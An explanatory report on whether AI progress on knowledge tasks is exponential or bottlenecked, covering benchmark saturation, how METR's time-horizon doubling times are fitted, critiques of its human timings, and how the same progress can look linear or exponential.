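# Is AI progress on knowledge tasks exponential or bottlenecked?

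## What would count as exponential growth, and what would count as a bottleneck

A knowledge task is a task whose inputs and outputs are information, such as code, analysis, text or the answer to an expert's question. Since about 2020, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become much better at such tasks. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training turns them into assistants that can reason in steps and use software tools. The improvement is widely accepted, but its shape is disputed. Some people think performance multiplies by a constant factor every few months and will go on doing so for years. Others think some scarce input or slow step holds progress back, or soon will.

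Most of the evidence concerns frontier models, meaning those among the most capable when released, and most of it comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. It is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them.

### The shapes of growth

In ordinary speech "exponential" means "very fast". The technical meaning is narrower: growth by a constant factor in each equal period. If a quantity has the size h0 at time t0 and doubles in every period of length D, then

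h(t) = h0 · 2^((t − t0)/D)

D is the doubling time. Suppose the quantity is the length of the jobs a model can finish, starting at one hour, and D is six months. After two years a model can finish 16-hour jobs, and after four years it can finish 256-hour jobs. This growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step up multiplies the quantity by the same amount. Exponential growth can also be slow. For example, savings at 1% interest grow exponentially but take about 70 years to double.

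Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Starting from one hour, a gain of one hour every six months would reach five hours after two years and nine after four. An S-curve over time accelerates, passes an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. Early on it looks almost exactly like an exponential, which is why people argue so much about fitting S-curves to AI data.

Superexponential growth is faster than exponential growth because the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling took six months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. No real quantity can do that, so superexponential growth can only last for a limited time.

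### Why percentage scores cannot settle the question

A percentage score cannot exceed 100%, so a score of 60% cannot double even once. Exponential growth in a test score must therefore end soon, however fast the model is improving.

An invented example shows how much this distorts. A model has an ability of 0 in year 0 and gains two points every year. Its score on a test is 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)), where a is its ability and d is the test's difficulty, so it scores 50% when the two are equal. The model takes three tests, with difficulties of 2, 6 and 10.

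| Year | Ability | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 6 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 4 | 8 | 99.8% | 88% | 12% |
| 5 | 10 | 100% | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 12 | 100% | 99.8% | 88% |

The model improved at the same rate throughout, but someone who had only the easy test would report rapid progress followed by a plateau from year 3, and someone who had only the hard test would report no progress for three years and then a sudden jump.

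We also can't tell from the scores whether that rate was linear or exponential. If each two-point step in ability corresponded to a doubling in the length of job the model can handle, the same percentages would describe exponential growth.

Lining up successive tests does not help much either. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that each benchmark measures something different, so the results cannot be joined into one long trend, and that nobody can forecast scores on tests that do not exist yet. Two attempts at a common scale are the time horizon, which rates a model by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks it can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

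### Real benchmarks, from launch to the latest score

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from genetics to international law, have flattened near the highest level the test can measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 by 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%.

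MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, then helped build a harder exam, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues presented in *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025. Its 2,500 questions have definite, checkable answers. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the best model at launch, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4% by February 2026. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields. *Humanity's Last Exam* had called a score above 50% plausible by the end of 2025, so the models were slightly behind that date, if anything. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 now leads Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* with 61.4%.

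Sources disagree on the starting point of that series. Lee gives 13.4% as the best score at release, while *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) starts from about 5%. The score has since grown by a factor of four and a half from the first figure, or twelve from the second.

Fortune (2025) reported a score of 26.6% in February 2025 for OpenAI's deep research, an agent that gathers information before it answers. That October, Bengio and colleagues put the leading systems at about 25%. Taken together, the two figures show no progress over eight months. The most likely explanation is that an agent with research tools has help that a bare model lacks, so the figures should not be plotted on the same trend line.

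AI models solved FrontierMath Tier 4 faster. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, had mathematicians, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, turn weeks of research into 50 problems with answers that a computer can check. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%, and that Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%, in one run. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch called the tier saturated. The latest score is 100%, for GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, in an Epoch run listed by the aggregator LLM Reference in *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

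The test changed over time. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text models could use on each problem tenfold, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026, it corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of faulty problems across all of FrontierMath at 42%.

Repairs therefore account for some of the rise, but not most of it. At launch, models had collectively solved three problems across all attempts. Even if we count only the 31 problems that needed no repair, three solved problems give a starting score of just 10%. The private set has 41 problems, so a score of 97.6% means one wrong answer.

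Leakage may also have inflated OpenAI's scores on FrontierMath, since OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see 28 of the original 48 private problems with their solutions. But five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved over two runs came from the 20 that Epoch withholds, which is evidence against simple leakage, at least for that model.

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Human participants spent about 2.3 minutes on each puzzle, according to ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, while the top AI models scored under 5% in the spring of 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's public contest reached 24%. Entrants had to run their systems offline, without the large commercial models, so this score does not show the level of the frontier. The company Poetiq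 used one of those models, GPT-5.2, to build a solver that writes a small program for each puzzle, runs it and fixes the errors. The Decoder expected it to beat all earlier configurations on the official test.

The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games whose rules the player must discover. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on it, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Scores on this test also depend heavily on the set-up. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score without changing the model, by keeping its earlier reasoning and by condensing long transcripts instead of cutting off their oldest part, as the standard set-up did.

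### What short lifetimes show

The rise in scores from 5% to near-perfect in fourteen months is informative. Models solved problems that specialists had expected to remain out of reach for much longer, and their approach to solving them also improved. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier models looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

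But a short lifetime is not evidence of exponential growth, because how long a test lasts depends on its range of difficulty as well as on how fast models improve. Humanity's Last Exam and Tier 4 appeared within six months of each other and were used on the same frontier models, yet one stands at 61% and the other is finished. Shrinking lifetimes would point to acceleration only if successive tests covered equally wide ranges of difficulty, and that can't be determined from the scores alone. The low starting scores are also partly due to design, because test makers try to write questions that current models fail.

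Saturation is also easy to overinterpret. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated only when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the observed ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. Their index divides the gap between the first and fifth models by the standard error of that gap to get R, then computes exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher.

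The index can be high when the leading models bunch together at a mediocre score, and small test sets produce ties more easily than large ones, so this result does not mean that models have mastered half of all tests. Akhtar and colleagues think that saturation often reflects a test's inability to distinguish between the leading models, not mastery of the task.

A series of increasingly difficult tests in one field is better evidence than any single test. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* covers five years of AI progress in mathematics. An early OpenAI system scored 55% on grade-school problems, while a group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. By 2023, a successor had scored 700 out of 800 on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance test. In 2026, OpenAI claimed solutions to hundreds of open problems.

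That is a large improvement, though its steps have no common unit. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) introduces the next test, 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. Astra, which scored 97.6% on Tier 4, solved two of them, or about 3%.

### What a bottleneck is

A bottleneck is an input or step so limiting that improving everything else adds little to the result. For example, a report might need six hours of analysis and two hours of waiting for a manager's approval. If AI doubles the speed of the analysis every year, the total time falls from 8 hours to 5 after one year, then to 3.5, 2.75 and about 2.4. After four years, the analysis runs sixteen times as fast, but the report arrives only about 3.4 times as fast. Faster analysis can never make the report arrive more than four times as fast, because the approval still takes two hours.

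If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/s). This is Amdahl's law, from computer engineering.

So exponential growth and a bottleneck can both be present, in different places. A bottleneck may occur in developing models, where computing power or training data could run short, or in using them, where someone must still check the output or supply missing context. It may also be temporary, since the manager in the example could stop requiring approval. Showing that a bottleneck exists requires identifying the limiting step and providing some evidence, beyond one disappointing model release, that improving the other steps no longer helps.

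### Three claims that people run together

"AI progress isn't exponential" can mean that growth was never exponential. Whether that is true depends on the measure, because the same data can look linear on one scale and exponential on another.

A bottleneck can also mean that growth is about to slow. This claim is compatible with every past doubling, but anyone making it needs to explain which limit will slow growth and roughly when. A flattening MMLU curve doesn't show either.

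A bottleneck can also mean that test scores grow while useful work does not. Lee expects the gap between what researchers can measure and what people care about to widen, because benchmarks favour self-contained tasks with clear answers, while tasks at work depend on other tasks and other people. Humanity's Last Exam concedes that a high score would not by itself suggest an ability to do autonomous research (quoted in a University of Sydney commentary, 2026). Bengio and colleagues noted in October 2025 that success rates in simulated customer service were still below 40%, in a year when exam scores had risen sharply.

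Evidence against one of these claims often doesn't affect the others. Someone can accept models' success on Tier 4 and still doubt that firms get more done. Weak productivity figures also don't refute the claim that model ability doubles every few months.

The main camps differ over which of these claims they accept. One camp, which includes Bengio and colleagues, sees fast, steady progress and thinks it is more likely to continue than to level off. Another expects superexponential growth once AI systems do much of the research that improves them. A third expects an S-curve because it thinks computing power, data or money will run short. Lee and Second Thoughts accept the rapid gains on tidy, checkable tasks but doubt that they carry over to messy ones. Some critics reject the exponential description altogether because they think it results from the scale people chose for plotting progress.

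## How the time horizon is measured and its doubling time fitted

The chart people most often cite for exponential progress comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) rated each model by its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person an hour.

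A horizon has no upper limit, so it can keep doubling, but it is easy to misread. METR ignores how long the model takes, so a model with a one-hour horizon might finish a one-hour task in a few minutes. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons can differ by a large factor between fields, so a model with a one-hour horizon on these tasks may not be able to do an hour of legal or medical work.

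### The tasks and the people who timed them

No existing test was both easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. As Second Thoughts explains, METR solved this problem by combining three sets of tasks and measuring every task by how long it takes humans.

The first version had 170 tasks. The shortest 66, which METR wrote and called software atomic actions (SWAA), take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the model must pick the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between 1 minute and 30 hours. The last seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that take eight hours each.

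For example, in a nine-minute task, the model must fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it must write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from sample files. In an eight-hour task, it must achieve a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies. Software scores every answer.

METR paid skilled people to attempt the same tasks and timed them. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, but didn't know the particular background of each task. Their 800 or so attempts took 2,529 hours in total.

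METR calculates a task's human time as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. The geometric mean of n times is the nth root of their product. If three people take one hour, one hour and eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is three hours and 20 minutes. The geometric mean suits METR's method, which uses the logarithm of time throughout, and it keeps one slow person from dominating the result.

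People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR had no human timings for 21 of the HCAST tasks and used its researchers' estimates instead.

### From test runs to a success curve

Each model attempts each task about eight times. It works inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it act on a computer and see the results. METR then counts each attempt as a success or a failure. If a task is scored on a continuous scale, the pass mark represents human performance. For RE-Bench, for example, the pass mark is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

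Many tasks are variations on one another, so METR groups them into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of nine similar tasks therefore counts as much as three unrelated ones.

The next step is to fit a success curve, which gives a model's probability of success as a function of human time. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR's original curve is

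log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · log2(t)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. α is higher for more capable models, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time t doubles. Logistic regression finds the α and β that best match the model's record of successes and failures.

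At the 50% point, success and failure are equally likely, so their ratio is 1 and the log-odds are 0. That leaves log2(t) = α/β, which means the horizon is

h = 2^(α/β)

Suppose t is in minutes, α is 3.54 and β is 0.6. Then α/β is 5.9 and the horizon is about 60 minutes. This model would succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. A slope of 0.6 is realistic for the early models. It makes the horizon at 80% success about five times shorter than at 50%, which is within the range of four to six times that Kwa and colleagues found.

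This calculation does not use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the exponential growth in METR's chart is therefore an empirical result, not an assumption of the statistical model.

The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. In the first data set this held well on average, with the logarithm of human time accounting for about 80% of the variation in success rates. It held less well at some task lengths. Success rates jump between the SWAA tasks and the longer ones, and Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

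### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is to plot each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the logarithms:

log2(h) = a + b · d

where d is the release date in days and b is the number of doublings per day. The doubling time is 1/b. Kwa and colleagues fitted this line to models from 2019 to early 2025 and got a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months.

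The table shows how the series has developed. Most values come from Kwa and colleagues or from Lee, who reviewed METR's chart in April 2026. METR changed its tasks and calculations over time, so small differences between neighbouring models mean little.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
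| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | on METR's chart from May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first paper already contained signs that the doubling time had recently been shorter than seven months. OpenAI's o3 was further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and a fit to the 2024 models gave a doubling time of 143 days.

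In January 2026, METR replaced its original suite (TH1) with a larger one called Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), TH1.1 has 228 tasks: 157 from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and the same 66 very short tasks as TH1. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days on the new suite, down from 165 days on the old one. Both fits used mostly the same models, so the drop reflects the change of tasks more than any change in AI progress. A different choice of reasonable tasks can therefore move the doubling time by a fifth.

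The starting year matters even more. On the new suite, METR got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A steady exponential would give roughly the same figure from any starting year, so either growth has sped up or something about the measurement changes along the series. The new points also fit a straight line slightly less well than the old ones did. METR used the old estimates of the first three points for both trend lines.

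In March 2026, METR corrected its modelling, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. That matters for any single model but makes only a small difference to a trend with about eight doublings in two years.

### How errors in two horizons affect the doubling time

Two models are enough to illustrate the calculation. In METR's January 2026 figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes. The ratio is 5.33, and log2(5.33) is about 2.4, so the horizon doubled about 2.4 times in 273 days, or once every 113 days.

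Small changes to the inputs change this result slightly. The post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* lists Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on the older suite, and using that value gives a doubling time of 120 days. If the March correction reduced Opus 4.5's time horizon by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the doubling time would be 130 days.

The published uncertainty is much larger than that. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR's first interval for the model extended above 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise from limited data. If we use 20 hours for this model and keep the earlier model at 60 minutes, the doubling time drops to 63 days.

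*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data from late November 2026, examines how errors in the human times would affect the results. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If such an error affected only Opus 4.5, its true horizon could be anywhere from 139 to 736 minutes, and the doubling time anywhere from 225 to 75 days.

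But an error of that kind would change every model's horizon by the same factor. If METR's testers were slow and every human time is 2.3 times too long, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon shrinks from 60 to 26 minutes and Opus 4.5's from 320 to 139. The ratio between them is still 5.33, and the doubling time is still 113 days. On a logarithmic chart, every point moves down by the same distance, so the slope stays the same.

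A suite with unusually easy or hard tasks has a similar effect. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a selection that happens to be easy for AI raises all the models' horizons together. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the slope of their trend than in any single model's horizon.

The interval for the doubling time takes the shared errors into account. It comes from 10,000 random samples of the data, each drawn by choosing task families, then tasks within those families, then runs of each task, with repeats allowed. For every sample, the horizons were recalculated and the line was fitted again. Because all models in a sample are tested on the same tasks, shared errors largely cancel out. The resulting 95% interval was 166 to 240 days, or roughly 19% either way, although the individual horizons had much wider intervals.

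The errors cancel only to the extent that the models share them. A model's horizon depends mostly on tasks close to the length at which it succeeds half the time, since it almost always passes much shorter tasks and fails much longer ones. Unusually easy five-hour tasks would raise Opus 4.5's measured horizon a lot but GPT-4's hardly at all. Two models released a few months apart therefore share most of their errors, while the earliest and latest models in the series may share few.

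### Why estimates blow up near the top of a suite

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the tasks used to measure the original horizons mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. Once a model's 50% point exceeds the length of most of the tasks, METR has to estimate its horizon by extending the curve to lengths for which there is little data.

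An invented example shows how much one task can change the estimated horizon. Suppose a suite has ten tasks that take eight hours each and nothing longer. A model passes six of them, and its success curve has a slope of 0.4 per doubling of task length, which is about what Opus 4.5's published horizons at 50% and 80% success imply. The log-odds of a 60% success rate are 0.41, so the curve reaches 50% about one doubling later, at 16 hours. If the model had passed five tasks, its horizon would have been eight hours. If it had passed seven, its horizon would have been almost 35 hours.

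The flatter slope makes this worse. With a slope of 0.6, like the earlier models', seven passes would have given a horizon of about 21 hours. If a model passed every task in the suite, the best-fitting curve would never fall to 50%, so the plain calculation would give an infinite horizon.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached this region in February 2026. METR first estimated its horizon at 14.5 hours, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours after the March correction. Lee reports that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Even on a logarithmic scale, the interval extends about twice as far above the estimate as below it. METR had enough tasks to establish that the model was good, but too few hard ones to estimate its horizon precisely.

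An interval like that is consistent with very different rates of progress. GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours in August 2025. If Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours six months later, the horizon doubled every three months. The lower end of the interval would mean a doubling time of about eight months, and the upper end about six weeks. METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy", and Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact.

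METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and said that it could not measure reliably above that level with its existing tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement on social media when the result came out, some of it from people who thought AI was "taking off". A lower bound can't support that conclusion, because it is compatible with a horizon of 16 hours or of 100. In June 2026, METR gave three different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said that they were not robust.

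Statistical methods can reduce the noise. Nguyen and Fithian tested a version of the curve in which all models have the same slope β and differ only in α, an idea from an earlier METR research note. It predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's original version on all but one of twelve measures. A shared slope lets data from other models steady the estimate for the newest one. But it can't replace the missing tasks, and the assumption of a shared slope becomes harder to check at task lengths where hardly any model has been tested.

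### The longer tasks of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with a new suite, TH2, which contains much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

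The new doubling time of 110 days falls between METR's earlier estimates of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, and is close to the 113 days we got from two models released in 2025. So the results on longer tasks do not suggest that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was only an artifact of a task suite that was too easy, and they do not show further acceleration.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is much shorter, though, than the original paper's seven months (207 days). Going from a 12-hour horizon to a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, takes 3.8 doublings. That is a little over a year at 3.6 months per doubling and more than two years at 207 days.

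Longer tasks solve one measurement problem but create another, because paying several engineers to spend a day on the same task is feasible, but paying them for a month is very expensive. Newsroom America describes the added tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than the old ones. The more a suite relies on such estimates, the more the trend depends on whether people misjudge long tasks by the same factor as short ones.

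If every estimate is twice the true time, the doubling time stays the same, but a bias that grows with task length changes it. Suppose the estimates are right for eight-hour tasks but twice too long for 128-hour tasks. A time horizon that rises from 8 to 128 hours has doubled four times, but the chart would show five doublings. If the chart then gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, the true value would be 4.5 months. Estimates that fall increasingly short on longer tasks would make progress look slower than it is.

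### Objections to the tasks and the human times

The chart's harshest critic, Nathan Witkin, doubts that it shows anything of substance (*Against the METR graph*). His objections concern the tasks, the people whose times define the scale, and the possibility that models had seen the answers. He was writing about the original task suite, but later versions use the same basic method.

METR agrees with much of what he says about the tasks. Its paper lists five ways they differ from real work. A program has to be able to score every answer, which limits how open-ended a task can be. The model doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. Resources such as time or money are rarely scarce, a single mistake is rarely fatal, and nothing in the environment changes unless the model changes it.

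Kwa and colleagues also scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors of this kind. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length. Witkin notes that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and he thinks METR should have made this its main result.

That would have described the abilities of early 2025 models more fairly, but it would not have changed the finding about growth, because performance on the messier half was rising at a similar rate and showed no sign of a plateau. However, even the messier half contained only tasks that a program could score. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the mix of tasks that makes up a software engineer's job.

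Witkin's second objection is that models may have memorised some of the answers. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's suite. Of those 35, eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks without public solutions. Memorised answers would raise the measured horizons, and could steepen the trend if newer models had seen more of them.

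METR also tested models on a small set of real coding jobs from its internal projects, which could not have been in the training data. The models did about as well as their time horizons predicted, as long as the human times came from outside contractors. This is some evidence that memorisation does not explain most of the earlier results, since the models should otherwise have done much worse.

The models did worse than predicted when the human times came from the code's maintainers. Contractors had taken 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on the same jobs because they had to learn the unfamiliar code first. In most jobs, people work on things they already know. If the same factors applied to Opus 4.5, a horizon of 320 minutes in contractor time would be between 18 and 64 minutes in maintainer time. This is probably the most important qualification to the hours on METR's chart. At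 113 days per doubling, the gap equals nine to fifteen months of progress.

Witkin mainly criticises the human timing. METR recruited its testers mostly through its employees' professional networks. For the original suite, 286 successful attempts covered the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, about three per task, and the same person often worked on several tasks. He argues that nobody can generalise from such a sample to software engineers as a whole. The problem remains in the larger suite. Nguyen and Fithian report about four attempts per task, and for 29% of the 228 tasks METR had no valid human time and used an expert's value instead.

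Witkin also objects that METR paid its testers $50 to $100 an hour, which rewarded them for being slow. But METR also paid the fastest tester on each task a bonus equal to their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task. On a task that took four hours on average, someone paid $100 an hour would earn $100 by taking an extra hour but might lose a $400 bonus. Testers with a real chance of being fastest therefore had an incentive to hurry, though Witkin's objection holds for the rest.

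All of this is a good reason not to take the hours literally. Kwa and colleagues conceded that their horizons might be wrong by a factor of ten but argued that the trend would still matter. At their doubling time of 207 days, a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so an error that large would shift when models reach any given horizon by a little under two years. They extrapolated that models would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031, but warned that this depended on the trend continuing and on the results carrying over to real work.

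ErnestScribbler tested the complaint about the human times more directly. METR's method treats each human time as exact, even when it is an estimate, and ignores failed attempts. Including the uncertainty in the times widened the intervals around the models' horizons by 14%. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that many people fail is harder than the successful times suggest. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis is an unreviewed blog post, and AI wrote most of its code, but the code is public and the result fits the argument about shared errors.

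METR's task times may have a bias that no one has tested for. If the stronger testers tended to take on the harder tasks, METR's times for those tasks are too short compared with its times for easy ones. METR would then be understating the horizons of the newest models the most, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

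## Why the same progress can look linear or exponential

Even with perfect human times for every task, METR's chart would measure progress in hours, which are only one possible unit. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours ten weeks later. If ability were proportional to hours, models would have gained more in those ten weeks than in the almost seven years between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, which is hard to believe. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) shows a good but not extraordinary gain of 5 points, from 150 to 155, compared with the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

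### Estimating ability from right and wrong answers

The ECI and METR's horizons both use ideas from item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that exam designers developed. These methods estimate test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the items together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A common form is

log(p/(1 − p)) = a · (θ − d)

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the test-taker's ability and d is the item's difficulty. The slope a describes how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger test-takers. The invented easy, medium and hard tests use a slope of 1, so a model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when its ability is two units above.

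The difficulties can be estimated from the models' scores. Suppose all slopes are 1, and models A and B take an easy test on which A scores 50% and B scores 88%. B is then two units above A. On a harder test, B scores 27% and C scores 73%, so C is two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, even though A and C never took the same test. With many models and tests, a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

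This scale has no natural zero. We could add 100 to every ability and every difficulty without changing any predictions, because the predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. "Twice as able" and "growth of 50% a year" therefore mean nothing on this scale. We can still compare gains, for example by asking whether models improved more this year than last year.

The choice between linear and exponential growth is partly a choice of notation. With a slope of 1, the formula above is equivalent to

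p/(1 − p) = e^θ / e^d

We could just as well call e^θ the model's ability and e^d the task's difficulty. Every prediction would stay the same, but if θ rises linearly, e^θ grows exponentially. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that θ rose by about 0.55 units a year for frontier models. On a test with a slope of 1, that multiplies the odds of success by about 1.7 each year, so the odds double about every 15 months. One person could therefore report linear growth and another exponential growth while agreeing about what the models can do.

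METR's success curve is a special case of the same formula, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β · (θ − log2(t))

The horizon is then 2^θ, so it doubles each time ability (θ) rises by one unit. Linear growth in ability and exponential growth in the horizon describe the same progress on different scales, as long as each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount.

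### How much of the exponential is built in

METR's raw results look much less dramatic than its chart. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives each model's horizon and its average score on METR's original suite. Some of these older horizons differ from METR's later figures.

| Model | Released | Average score | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 16% | 9 seconds |
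| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 36% | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 48% | 19 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 56% | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60% | 56 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 65% | 91 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 70% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 75% | 4 hours 49 minutes |

From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the average score rose by only five percentage points, while the horizon more than doubled. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that a lot of money had bought a small improvement.

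This has led to the complaint that the exponential is nearly built into METR's method. One critic recovered the exponential trend from the models' average scores alone, without considering which tasks each model had solved, by assuming the same slope for every success curve.

A rough calculation shows why this works. METR's original tasks took people between one second and 30 hours, a range of 16.7 doublings. Suppose the tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, and each model solved every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Each rise of six percentage points in the average score would then add one doubling to the horizon. The 39-point rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 would give 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. The actual horizons in the table doubled every 171 days, so the estimate from the average score alone is off by about 12%.

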